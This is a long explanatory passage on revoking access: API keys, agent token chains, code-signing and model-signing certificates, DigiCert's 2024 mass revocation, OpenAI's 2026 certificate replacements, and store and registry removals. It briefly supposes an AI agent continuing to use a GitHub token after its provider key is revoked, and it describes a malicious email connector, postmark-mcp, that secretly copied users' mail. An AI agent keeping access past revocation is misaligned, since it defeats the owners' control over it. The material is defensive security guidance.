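An ordinary answer ends within minutes, so cutting it off early matters only if the content is dangerous. Voice sessions can last longer. As of 2025, OpenAI let developers give a user's device a temporary credential for starting a voice conversation, and according to its documentation, a session could continue after the credential expired. To end these sessions, a provider needs a list of them and the account that opened each one.

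Batch jobs let a developer submit many requests together at a lower price. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed up to 24 hours for a batch to finish. Brackley could submit 50,000 requests at 11:59 and lose its key at noon. If the batch keeps running and Brackley has another working key in the same workspace, it can collect far more answers that evening than the thief in the Google example could obtain. If every key has been revoked, Brackley can't collect the results, and the batch only wastes the provider's computing power. The provider should cancel the batch if it has excluded the developer. After a theft, it should ask Brackley first, since the batch may be Brackley's own work.

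In 2025 Anthropic let any key in a workspace use files that another key in that workspace had uploaded, so revoking the uploader's key did not cut off access to them. A provider should usually block access to a developer's files and fine-tuned models (models the developer has trained further on its own examples) before it deletes anything. If Brackley is cleared a week later, it will want them back, and a fine-tuned model could take weeks to recreate. If Brackley isn't cleared, investigators may need them as evidence.

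### Agents and the tokens they pass on

An agent is harder to shut down because it can hold credentials from several companies. Suppose a customer asks Brackley's agent to fix a bug. The agent uses the provider's model and holds a GitHub token that lets it change the customer's code. It gives a narrower token to a second agent, which runs the tests and obtains a third token for a cloud service.

If the provider revokes Brackley's key, the first agent can no longer use the provider's model, but its GitHub token still works. The agent could switch to another company's model and keep using the token, or a thief could copy the token and use it without a model. GitHub or the customer has to revoke that token, as Salesforce and Salesloft did with the tokens held by the Drift chat agent.

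Revoking the GitHub token may not affect the tokens further down the chain. OAuth's 2020 standard for exchanging one token for another does not automatically link the two, so whether revoking the old token also cancels the new one depends on the system.

Suppose each of the three tokens lasts 60 minutes and the servers check only signatures and expiry times. The user withdraws permission at noon, and the authorisation server cancels the grant just after issuing the first token. The first agent exchanges that token at 12:59 for a second, which lasts until 13:59. The second agent exchanges the second token at 13:58 for a third, which lasts until 14:58, so an agent can still use the user's permission nearly three hours after it was withdrawn.

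One remedy is to forbid a new token from outlasting the one it came from, so all three would expire by 13:00. Another is to put the same grant number in every token in the chain and have each server check whether that grant is still valid. This stops the agents sooner, but it brings back the lookups that signed tokens were meant to avoid. The extra lookups are probably worth it for an agent that can change code or spend money, while the expiry rule is adequate for one that only reads public web pages.

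CAEP could be used to send revocation notices along such a chain, since Cappalli and Tulshibagwale wrote it for "human or robotic users". But the sender has to know which companies hold tokens derived from the original, and a receiver has to act on the notice. The sender can't know who holds them if an agent passes on tokens without recording where they went. Developers should therefore have their agents log every token they hand over, including its recipient and expiry date.

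### Checking that the access has ended

The provider first disables key creation and token refresh for Brackley's organisation, so that nobody can obtain new credentials during the revocation. Once its own tests confirm that both have stopped, it revokes every credential on its list and records the time. In an emergency, it can disable and revoke at the same time, provided that it afterwards looks for credentials created in the meantime.

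Next it sends test requests, or probes, with a revoked credential. Brackley can use its own deleted key. Many providers store only a scrambled form of each key and can't recover the original, so they can instead create a test key of the same type in Brackley's organisation beforehand and revoke it with the others. This measures how fast revocations spread, but it won't reveal whether someone left one of Brackley's real keys off the list.

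A harmless request, such as one for the list of available models, is enough to test whether a revoked key still works. The provider should normally count only error 401 as a rejection, since requests made with a working key can also fail with error 403 or 429.

A single rejected request is weak evidence that a key or token has been revoked everywhere, because some servers may still accept it. The table gives the number of test requests needed for a 95% chance that at least one is accepted, assuming each request reaches a server at random.

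| Share of requests still accepted | Chance that one probe is rejected | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 51% | 5 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

At Leon's rate of three to five requests a second, 299 probes take between one and two minutes. But probes from one place may keep reaching the same few servers, so sending more of them may add little. Sending probes from several regions helps, because results from a single region can mislead. In Leon's tests, the key failed most of the time from South-East Asia while it still worked for about half of the requests from Europe.

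The provider also has to decide how long to keep probing. If Leon's ten trials were typical and independent, an eleventh would have a 1 in 11 chance of lasting longer than all of them. He recommends treating the deletion of a Google key as a 30-minute operation, which is seven minutes longer than the longest window he saw. For signed tokens, the provider should wait until the expiry time of the last token issued before the revocation.

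Meanwhile, the provider should watch the logs for real requests made with the revoked credentials. The logs show whether anyone got in and which files they downloaded before the credentials stopped working, so the provider can warn the files' owners. The provider still needs probes to check whether a thief could get in. If a thief gives up after two minutes, the last accepted request in the logs might suggest that the key worked for only two minutes when it actually worked for 16.

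Leon found that Google's usage graph groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN", so customers cannot tell from the graph whether a rejected request came from the thief or from a forgotten program with a key deleted last year. Accepted requests are the ones that matter while a deleted key still works, and these appear under the key used. A provider designing its own logs should keep a separate identifier for each deleted key.

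Finally, the provider records the time of the last accepted request for each credential, whether the request came from a probe or a real user. For a key issued by a cloud reseller, the provider has to ask the reseller for that time. If requests that look like Brackley's still arrive after the latest of these times, they are using a credential the provider missed.

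## Revoking signing certificates and keys

When the provider revokes one of Brackley's API keys, the provider's servers reject the key. A signing certificate is harder to revoke because customers' computers check it. Apple can record a revocation at once, but the revocation has no effect on a Mac until that Mac checks the certificate with Apple or receives an updated list of revoked certificates.

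### How a Mac checks an app

Suppose a customer downloads Brackley's desktop app and opens it for the first time. The Mac makes roughly these checks:

1. It tests the app's signature and the chain of certificates behind it.
2. It reads the timestamp, a signed statement from a separate server that the signature existed at a certain time. If Brackley's certificate was valid then, the app passes even if the certificate has since expired.
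3. It checks whether Apple has revoked the certificate.
4. It looks for the notarisation ticket that Apple issued after scanning this build.

According to *How does Gatekeeper know if an executable is Notarized*, the developer can attach the ticket to the app, or Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that vets software, can look it up online. Mothers Ruin Software examined the format and found that Gatekeeper needs only the program's digest, a short code computed from its contents, to check whether Apple has notarised it. Changing the program changes the digest, so each new version needs its own ticket.

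Apple can therefore withdraw a single build without revoking the developer's certificate. A developer in Apple Developer Forums' *Programmatically Detected if a Notarization Ticket has been Revoked* describes apps that have valid signatures but revoked tickets, and that Gatekeeper would refuse to run. If one version of Brackley's app contained spyware, Apple could revoke that version's ticket and leave the others working. Revoking the certificate would affect everything Brackley had signed with it.

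### Lists, online checks and short-lived certificates

A certification authority can publish a list of the certificates it has revoked for devices to download and search. According to CryptoHack, a site that teaches cryptography, browsers stopped using this method as the lists grew, especially after the 2014 Heartbleed flaw forced authorities to revoke certificates in bulk.

The next method was the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the device asks the authority's server about a single certificate. The device doesn't have to download a list, but it depends on the server, and its requests reveal to the authority something about what the user is doing. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, shut down its OCSP service in 2025, partly for privacy reasons.

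A newer method, CRLite, compresses the list enough for a device to store it easily. It uses Bloom filters, compact tables that match every item on a list but sometimes also match items that aren't on it. Suppose there are 100 million certificates, a million of them revoked, and each filter wrongly matches 1% of the certificates it doesn't store. The first filter matches all the revoked certificates and about 990,000 valid ones. A second filter stores those 990,000, but it also matches about 10,000 revoked certificates, so a third filter stores those. The mistakes shrink with each further pair of filters until none remain. This works only if the filters' builder knows every certificate that exists, which public logs make possible for websites.

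Finally, an authority can issue certificates that expire so soon that nobody needs to revoke them. The industry's rules for website certificates don't require revocation for those that last seven days or less.

| Method | When a device learns of a revocation | If the device is offline | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | At its next download | It uses the last list | The list can become very large |
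| Online check | When its saved reply expires | It has to guess | It depends on a server and reveals what the user opens |
| Compact list | At its next update | It uses the last list | The builder must know every certificate |
| Short-lived certificate | Never, but the certificate soon expires | It needs only a clock | The holder must renew constantly |

Short-lived certificates protect software less than they protect websites. A website presents its certificate on every visit, so a thief can't use an expired one. A signed app keeps a timestamp showing when it was signed, so malware that a thief signed while the certificate was valid still passes signature checks after the certificate expires. A short lifetime limits how long the thief can sign new malware, but someone still has to block the malware already signed.

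Apple has used both local lists and online checks to identify revoked certificates. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS has checked app signatures online for over 2 years* (2020), Macs once kept revocations in a local database that Apple updated every couple of weeks. Apple stopped updating it in August 2019, and newer versions of macOS checked certificates online when they loaded signed code. Outsiders had trouble working this out, and the same site's *Code signatures* (2020), published a month before the other article, had suggested that Macs mostly learned of revocations from a background task that ran every three days.

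### When the status server does not answer

A Mac that can't reach the status server can either open the app without checking for a revocation or refuse to open it, just as a provider's server that has lost its lookup service can either allow or refuse access. Macs normally open the app, so an attacker who controls the network can hide a revocation by blocking the query.

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, its certificate status server became extremely slow. Macs could still connect to it, so they waited for a reply, and apps took minutes to open. Users found that disconnecting from the internet solved the problem because the Mac then stopped waiting.

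Apple reduced the damage by letting Macs cache replies for longer, according to *Can't open apps on macOS*. As with API keys, this also lets a revoked certificate keep working for longer. Apple promised encrypted checks and better protection against server failures.

The same article raises the question of why Apple doesn't send Macs a compact list of revoked developer certificates, since it revokes far fewer certificates than the web's authorities do. That would have prevented the slowdown, but it would be an improvement only if Apple updated the list often. With updates every two weeks, as with the old database, malware could run for up to two weeks after Apple revoked its certificate.

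### Why the revocation date matters

Suppose Brackley releases a new version of its app on the first of each month from January to June. A thief copies its signing key on 10 April and signs some spyware on 20 April. Brackley discovers the theft on 5 June. If devices compare each signature's timestamp with the date on the revocation, the result depends on which date Brackley gives:

| Date on the revocation | Brackley's releases that still run | The spyware |
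|---|---|---|
| 5 June (discovery) | All six | Still runs |
| 10 April (theft) | January to April | Blocked |
| 1 January | None | Blocked |

The date of the theft is the best choice, but Brackley must re-sign the May and June releases with a new key. Under a similar proposal in Openwall's archive of a security mailing list (2026), each revocation would include the time of the last signature known to predate the compromise, and developers would have to re-sign any later releases. Earlier signatures would remain valid, though users should be told that the key was later compromised.

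The timestamp has to come from an outside service. Otherwise someone who stole the signing key could set a computer's clock back and sign spyware that seemed to predate the theft.

Developers often don't know exactly when a theft happened. If Brackley knew only that it fell between 15 March and 20 April, the safe revocation date would be 15 March, and Brackley would have to re-sign the April release as well. AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer* describes a signing service that lets customers move the date earlier but never later. Choosing too early a date therefore permanently invalidates the signatures on good software, while a date that is too late can be corrected, though the malware keeps running until it is. If the thief may already have signed something, it is usually better to start with an early date, because the developer can re-sign its own releases.

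Some systems do not protect older software in this way. When OpenAI replaced its certificate for Mac apps in 2026, it warned that versions signed with the old certificate might stop working, including those signed before any theft could have happened.

### OpenAI's two replacements in 2026

On 31 March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran that version. The job had access to the certificate and notarisation credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex's command-line tool and the Atlas browser.

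OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the job received the certificate. It treated the certificate as compromised anyway. By 10 April, when it announced the incident, it had released apps signed with a new certificate and stopped new notarisation under the old one. It scheduled the old certificate's revocation for 8 May, 38 days after the exposure.

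OpenAI gave two reasons for not revoking the certificate immediately. First, a thief could sign a fake ChatGPT app but could no longer get it notarised, so macOS would block it unless the user overrode the warning. Second, revocation might make macOS block genuine apps that people were downloading or opening for the first time. Waiting gave users time to update from within the apps. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

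This was a reasonable plan because blocking notarisation removed most of the danger without affecting anyone's existing apps. However, the job also held notarisation credentials, so a thief might have got malware past Apple's scan between 31 March and the block. OpenAI reviewed everything notarised with its old certificate and found nothing unexpected, which is fairly strong evidence that nobody did.

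Notarisation may also protect less against malware that is already on a Mac. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020) reports that macOS ran its full check, including notarisation, on files with a "quarantine" mark, which browsers add to downloads. If that was still true in 2026, a malicious program could have installed a fake OpenAI app without the mark and avoided the full check. Revoking the certificate would have prevented this.

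The replacement certificate did not last long. On 13 May, five days after the date set for revoking the old one, OpenAI announced that another attack had exposed its signing keys. The attackers had put malicious code into packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and stole "limited credential material" from code repositories those employees could access, which contained signing certificates.

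After the TanStack attack, OpenAI again stopped new notarisation, re-signed its apps and gave Mac users about a month, until 12 June, to update. It repeated its earlier reasons almost word for word, but this time it confirmed that some credentials had been stolen, without saying whether they included the signing keys. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. After the earlier Axios attack, it had thought the certificate had probably not been stolen.

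The second attack also affected keys for Windows, iOS and Android. Notarisation is an Apple system, so it can't explain why waiting was safe on Windows, and OpenAI gave no revocation date for its Windows certificate. OpenAI told Windows and iPhone users that they didn't need to do anything. This may be because Windows can accept signatures with timestamps from before the revocation date. iPhone users get their apps from the App Store, where Apple adds its own signature.

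Replacing a key helps only if the developer protects the new one better. After the Axios attack, OpenAI began introducing a setting that blocks newly published packages, which gives other people time to spot malware in them, but the two employees' devices had not yet received it. Mac users who had updated by 8 May therefore had to update again by 12 June.

The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* confirms the dates and steps but relies mostly on OpenAI's own post. No independent investigator has published an account of what the attackers took from OpenAI.

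### When the platform distrusts the developer

OpenAI was replacing its own certificate, so it could prepare the new apps first and choose a convenient date. A platform that distrusts a developer usually can't wait, because the developer could keep signing harmful software in the meantime. It also has to refuse the developer a new certificate. A revocation date that spares older releases makes little sense unless the platform believes those releases are safe.

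Revoking a certificate can affect more than the app that prompted the revocation. Apple issues "enterprise" certificates so that companies can install their own apps on employees' iPhones without going through the App Store. Facebook used one to distribute Facebook Research, an app that tracked how people used their phones. Facebook paid users aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month, according to Fortune's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019). When Apple revoked the certificate in January 2019, Facebook also lost approval to test apps and use tools on iPhones.

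The news site TechCrunch reported on the app on 29 January, and Apple revoked the certificate by the next morning. Apple called Facebook's conduct "a clear breach of their agreement". MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019) reports that Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped opening too, because Facebook had signed them with the same certificate. Employees lost test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and the apps they used for transport and lunch. MobileSyrup (2019) quotes a memo in which a Facebook vice president told staff to download the public versions, which the revocation did not affect because they came from the App Store.

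TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019) calls Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate a punishment. Apple said it had acted to protect users and their data, and that aim is enough to explain why the internal apps stopped working. Facebook Research was distributed outside the App Store, so Apple couldn't stop it by removing a listing, and revoking its certificate also disabled the internal apps that shared it.

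Apple restored Facebook's certification the next day. Facebook said it was still "in the process of getting our internal apps up and running", perhaps because it had to sign them again. The interruption was short, and Facebook ended the Research app on iPhones. But Apple might not have responded so quickly to a small company whose staff depended on internal apps.

A developer can limit this kind of damage by using different certificates for unrelated products, if the platform allows it. This would help most after a theft. It would help less if the platform distrusted the developer, because the platform might then revoke more than one certificate. Apple warned that companies that misused enterprise certificates would have their "certificates", in the plural, revoked.

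### The 24-hour deadline and DigiCert

Apple issues its own certificates for Mac and iPhone apps and decides when to revoke them. Authorities that issue certificates for public websites have less freedom because they follow rules agreed by the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certification authorities and browser makers. An authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if, for example, someone has stolen its private key or the check on who controls the website was faulty. It has up to five days for less urgent problems, such as inaccurate information in the certificate. Browsers can stop trusting an authority that breaks these rules, which would make its certificates almost useless.

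In July 2024 DigiCert discovered a fault in how it checked that customers controlled their domain names. A customer proved control by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's public records, and in one version of this check the value had to begin with an underscore. DigiCert (2024) traced the fault to a redesign that began in August 2019, after which one path through its system neither added the underscore nor looked for it. The fault affected about 0.4% of the relevant checks.

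The underscore ensures that the random value can't match a real domain name. DigiCert called the chance of an accidental match practically negligible, since the value contained at least 150 random bits. But on websites that let users create their own subdomains, a user could deliberately name one after the random value and obtain a certificate for the whole site. Such sites often forbid names that begin with an underscore, which would block this. So the fault could matter for a few websites, though probably not for most of the customers affected.

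In *DigiCert*, the company's report posted on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Rowley (2024) counts 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. DigiCert filed its first report at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but didn't finish identifying the certificates until 22:36. It started the 24-hour countdown to revocation then, about 20 hours after the first report.

At first DigiCert told customers it could allow no extensions. One customer, Alegeus Technologies, which runs health-benefit accounts, asked a US court to stop the revocation. The court granted a temporary restraining order at about 19:00 UTC on 30 July, less than four hours before the deadline.

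The CA/Browser Forum's slides *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarise Alegeus's case. Alegeus argued that millions of people could lose access to their health accounts, that DigiCert had caused the problem, and that a seven-day delay would do no harm. It also called the deadline "self-imposed", which was wrong because DigiCert was following the industry's rules. A court can grant a temporary restraining order after hearing only one side, and according to the slides, this court did not have all the contract documents. Customers have to accept that a certificate authority may revoke their certificates immediately if the rules require it.

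The order protected only Alegeus, but within an hour DigiCert decided to delay some other customers' revocations too, by up to five days. It said some customers ran critical infrastructure and couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting important services. CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also warned of temporary disruption to websites and applications.

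DigiCert intended the extra time only for customers with exceptional circumstances. So many customers claimed to have them that on 1 August it stopped reviewing the claims and extended the deadline for everyone who hadn't finished. It revoked the website certificates on 3 August and 1,308 certificates for encrypted email by 9 August. DigiCert and Alegeus settled their dispute during that first week.

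### Fixed deadlines and exceptions

The strongest argument for a fixed deadline is that a certificate authority can't judge thousands of extension requests in a day. If half of DigiCert's 6,807 customers had asked for more time and each request had taken 15 minutes to review, DigiCert would have needed about 850 hours of work, or 35 people reviewing requests for 24 hours without a break.

Customers who expect an extension also have less reason to automate certificate replacement, and DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still did it by hand. Authorities compete for customers, so one that grants extensions freely may attract business from stricter rivals. The people who visit the affected websites cannot argue for a prompt revocation. One commenter on DigiCert's report asked what analysis DigiCert had done of the risk to them, and it did not provide one in its replies.

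*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) reports that DigiCert was also under pressure because Google had announced a month earlier that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, a rival authority, after a series of failures that included late revocations. If courts can routinely delay a revocation, browser makers will find it harder to hold authorities to the deadline.

Many customers who had done nothing wrong couldn't replace their certificates within 24 hours. Some never saw the notice, others mistook the email for a fraud, and even some with automatic renewal ran out of time. For most of them the fault probably created no real danger, but revoking the certificates on schedule would certainly have caused harm if, for example, a hospital's systems had stopped working. Delay would have been more dangerous if a key had been stolen, because each extra hour would have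 given the thief more time to use it.

Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that the team had no authority to grant exceptions to the industry's rules and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. It also said that this delay alone would not be a reason to punish the company. In effect, a certificate authority may miss the deadline if it explains why publicly and doesn't delay repeatedly.

DigiCert's experience is a good reason to decide on exceptions in advance. A certificate authority could ask customers when they buy a certificate which systems they can't update within a day, then either help automate the updates or move those systems to private certificates, which browsers don't regulate. Participants in the discussion also suggested checking each domain by several methods, so that a fault in one wouldn't require revocation if another had succeeded. DigiCert liked that idea but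 committed only to supporting a system that notifies customers' software when it should renew early.

### Signatures on AI models

A developer can also sign a model's weights, so that users can tell whether someone has replaced or altered them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this. The signing program computes a digest for each file in the model, lists the digests and signs the list. A user's program recomputes the digests and compares them with the signed list. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

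The format works with ordinary keys and certificates, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure. Brackley's training program proves its identity by logging in through a service such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the certificate and signature. Users can still check the signature years later because the log shows that Brackley made it while the certificate was valid.

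Revoking the certificate is usually pointless because it expires almost immediately. Sigstore summarises its approach as "revoke artifacts, not keys". Each user, or each hub on users' behalf, keeps a list of the identities it trusts to sign a model, and withdraws trust by changing that list.

Suppose Brackley publishes version 1 of its model in March and version 2 in June. On 10 July a thief takes over its account and signs a malicious version 3. A customer has three main options:

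| Change to the customer's policy | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 | A later version 4 from the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject version 3 by its digest | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Stop trusting Brackley's identity | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Trust only signatures logged before 10 July | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

Sigstore's *Don't Panic* describes the first two options and warns that removing an identity can also block good software that nobody else has signed. The third works like the revocation date on an ordinary certificate. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that Sigstore can do the same for its own keys, marking a key with the time it was compromised so that earlier signatures still verify. Once Brackley has recovered its account, the customer can again trust new signatures from the same identity while still rejecting any made during the theft.

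The log helps Brackley find everything the thief signed, because users' programs reject signatures that aren't in it. But nobody can delete an entry, even a fraudulent one (KubeCon 2025, conference programme). Version 3 will keep passing a customer's check until that customer updates its policy.

A short-lived certificate doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the developer's system at signing time. In the TanStack attack, malicious code took a login token from the memory of TanStack's build system and used it to publish 84 packages. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, confirms that all of them carried valid signatures that showed TanStack's real identity and the correct repository.

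Model signing also depends on users checking signatures. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to run a command that names the IBM identity they expect as the signer. Someone who skips that step can load a model whose signer everyone else has rejected. A hub can protect such users by checking signatures before it offers a download, as CoSAI recommends, but only for models they get from that hub.

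### Nikon's camera certificates

Some cameras follow C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of an image's origin and later edits. Nikon added C2PA support to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025.

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to misuse the Nikon Z6 III's image-signing feature. The camera could combine several exposures into one picture, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) explains that this let a user merge an unsigned photo into a signed image. The signature was technically valid, even though the camera hadn't taken the whole picture.

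Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. About two weeks later it told registered users by email that it would stop issuing certificates, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It also said it would revoke all the certificates it had already issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

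Suspending the service was the easier decision because it only stopped photographers from obtaining new certificates, while revoking existing certificates also cast doubt on genuine pictures. Nikon couldn't avoid this by choosing a particular revocation date, because the flaw had been there since the feature's release and no earlier signatures were reliable. It was also impossible to tell a genuine photo from a merged one by its signature alone.

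The revocation also depends on relying parties, in this case the websites and programs that show people where a picture came from. If one of them checks only the signature, it will still present a merged image as authentic.

A software company can re-sign a good app after its certificate has been revoked, but re-signing doesn't help a photographer with a picture taken on 30 August, because the new signature wouldn't show that the camera had captured the scene that day.

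## Removing models and software from distribution, and the copies that remain

A store or hub that no longer wants to carry Brackley's work can hide the listing, block new downloads, block updates to copies people already have, or disable those copies. Hiding the listing means fewer people come across it, but barely affects someone who has the direct link. Disabling installed copies can stop paying customers in the middle of their work.

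### What each store, registry and hub can do

Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, can apply several separate restrictions to an app. Google's *Enforcement Process* describes "Limited Visibility", which makes an app harder to find but still available to anyone with a direct link. Under "Limited Regions", people in the excluded regions can't download the app, and existing users there keep a working copy that gets no more updates. Removal ends downloads until the developer submits a version that follows the rules. Suspension also bars the developer from reusing the suspended files, and several suspensions can end the account. Google also terminates any new account that a terminated developer opens.

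Google disables installed copies with Play Protect, a malware scanner on Android devices. According to Google's *On-device protections*, it scans each device daily and checks apps from every source, including those never on Google Play. It deletes the most harmful apps automatically. It disables less harmful ones but keeps their data, and the user can switch them back on. Linux Today's *Google vanishes Android apps from citizen phones* reports an early case in which Google remotely deleted two apps for breaking its terms. Under its Play terms (2024), Google could also remove purchased content from a device if it lost the rights to that content.

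Apple asks developers of outdated, rarely downloaded apps to submit an update within 90 days, and delists the app if they don't (Apple, *App Review Help*). Existing copies remain fully functional and can still sell in-app purchases (Apple, *App Store Improvements*). By contrast, when Google removes an app from Google Play, existing users may no longer be able to buy anything in it, so the app could still open but no longer bring in income for its developer.

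If an app is malicious, Apple removes it from the store immediately and can notify the people who downloaded it. MacRumors' *Apple's Ability to Deactivate Malicious App Store Apps* (2008) reported signs of a blacklist that could deactivate apps already on iPhones. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed days later that Apple could do this. On Macs, Apple can revoke an app's notarisation ticket or its developer's certificate.

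Package registries have less control over installed copies. npm and PyPI, public libraries of reusable code for JavaScript and Python programmers, have no control over a computer after it downloads their files. The same is true of Hugging Face, the best-known hub for AI models. The table gives the position of these three, and of AI connectors, as of 2025.

| Channel | Hide the listing | Block new downloads | Block updates | Disable existing copies |
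|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Play Protect |
| Apple's App Store | At the developer's request | Yes | Yes | Apple said in 2008 that it could |
| npm | No, but it can show a warning at installation | Yes | Yes | No |
| PyPI | No, but installers can skip a faulty version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | Only by making the model private, which also blocks downloads | Yes | Yes | No |
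| Connector on the developer's server | Yes | Yes, though some users can add its address by hand | No | Yes, by refusing to call the server |
| Connector on the user's computer | Yes | Yes, from that directory | Only if updates come through the directory | Only if the assistant checks a list of blocked connectors |

A connector lets an AI assistant use an outside service, such as a customer's email. Many connectors run on their developer's server, which the assistant calls each time it needs them. The company behind the assistant can therefore cut off existing users as well as new ones. In late 2025, OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT apps let the company remove any app at any time, for any reason and without notice. But OpenAI can't stop developers from changing what their servers do after their apps pass review.

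Other connectors run on the user's computer, and removing them from a directory doesn't stop installed copies from working. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let assistants send email, secretly copied every message to an address its developer controlled. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about this, but installed copies kept forwarding email until users uninstalled them.

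### Why blocking updates can leave users less safe

Suppose Brackley has a phone app with 40,000 users in Brazil, and Google stops distributing the app there because of a dispute over its advertising. A month later, someone finds a flaw that lets a malicious file steal the passwords saved in the app. Brackley fixes it within a day, but its Brazilian users can't get the fix. They would have been safer if Google had blocked new downloads but allowed updates.

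When developers withdraw their own apps from Google's store, existing users still receive updates, according to Google help pages quoted in *How to Remove an App from the Store*. Apple instead cancels any pending automatic updates when a developer takes an app off sale, according to *How to provide updates after you remove an app from sale*, a guide for developers.

If the store distrusts the developer, though, blocking updates is sensible, because an update is the easiest way to put malware on thousands of devices at once. Leaving the old copies running unchecked then makes little sense, since the developer may have hidden something in them too. A store that is unsure could accept only security fixes and have a person review each one before release.

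### The left-pad removal

Removing a package can also break software whose authors have never heard of it. Most programs are built from other people's packages, which in turn use others. If ten packages use Brackley's code directly, ten more use each of those, and ten more use each package in that second group, then 1,110 packages depend on Brackley. Each time someone builds one of them on a clean machine, the build program downloads the whole chain of packages, and the build fails if one is missing.

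On 22 March 2016, software builds began to fail around the world after the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew all 273 of his packages from npm. He was protesting npm's decision to give the name of his package kik to the messaging company Kik, which wanted it. The builds failed because popular tools depended indirectly on another of his packages, left-pad. It was 11 lines long and added characters to the start of a piece of text until it reached a given length.

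Another programmer published an identical replacement within about ten minutes, but as version 1.0.0, and many packages specifically required version 0.0.3. npm then took the unusual step of restoring Koçulu's version 0.0.3 against his wishes. The disruption lasted about two and a half hours. Programs already built kept working because they contained their own copy of the code.

npm changed its rules a week later so that authors could freely withdraw a package only within 24 hours of publishing it. As of 2025, the limit was 72 hours, and only if no other public package depended on it. After that, the package also had to have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week. Authors who couldn't withdraw a package could mark it as deprecated, which shows a warning to anyone who installs it. npm itself could still remove malware, and it normally put an empty placeholder in its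 place.

These rules protect people who depend on a package, but they also let strangers prevent its removal. Around New Year 2024, a programmer published a package called "everything" that depended on every other public package on npm. It was a joke, but because every package now had a dependent, authors couldn't withdraw even packages that nobody used, and npm had to intervene.

Removing a model can cause similar failures, because many programs download a model from a hub by name when they start. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including a widely used copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Programs that downloaded it under Runway's name stopped working unless they had a saved copy. Other people soon uploaded the same model under a new name, but developers still had to change the name in their code.

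A removal may also free the old name for someone else. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed in September 2025 that they could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and upload their own models there. Some of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still pointed to the old names and would deploy the new models. A hub that deletes Brackley's account should therefore permanently reserve its name, because otherwise a program that would have failed safely may download a stranger's files.

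### PyPI's quarantine

In August 2024, PyPI's administrators began quarantining suspicious projects. Before that, they had little choice but to delete a project or leave it available while they investigated. A quarantined project stays in PyPI's database, but the standard installer can no longer find its files, and the owner can't change or delete anything. An administrator then examines the code and either restores the project or removes it permanently.

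Mike Fiedler, who works on PyPI's security, reported at the end of 2024 that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. This suggests that they rarely quarantined a harmless project, though some owners may not have noticed the quarantine or bothered to object. The figure is also weak evidence about popular packages, since most malware on PyPI is in new projects with few users.

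A quarantine can be lifted, but builds that need the package fail until it is. If only one version is faulty, the project's owner can "yank" it instead. Installers then skip that version unless a program asks for it by its exact number. If npm had had this rule in 2016 and Koçulu had yanked left-pad, programs that asked for exactly version 0.0.3 would have kept building. Yanking is a poor way to deal with malware because programs that ask for the exact version would still install it.

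Fiedler also proposed quarantining a project automatically once enough trusted people had reported it. Malware would then have less time to spread outside office hours. For a package with millions of users, mistaken or malicious reports could break dependent software, as the removal of left-pad did, so requiring a human decision for such packages would be reasonable.

### Android developer verification

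Android users have always been able to install apps from websites and stores other than Google Play. Google could remove Brackley's app from Google Play, but Brackley could still distribute it elsewhere, and the only obstacle was Play Protect. Google is now changing this with developer verification, a programme that links apps to developers whose identities Google has checked.

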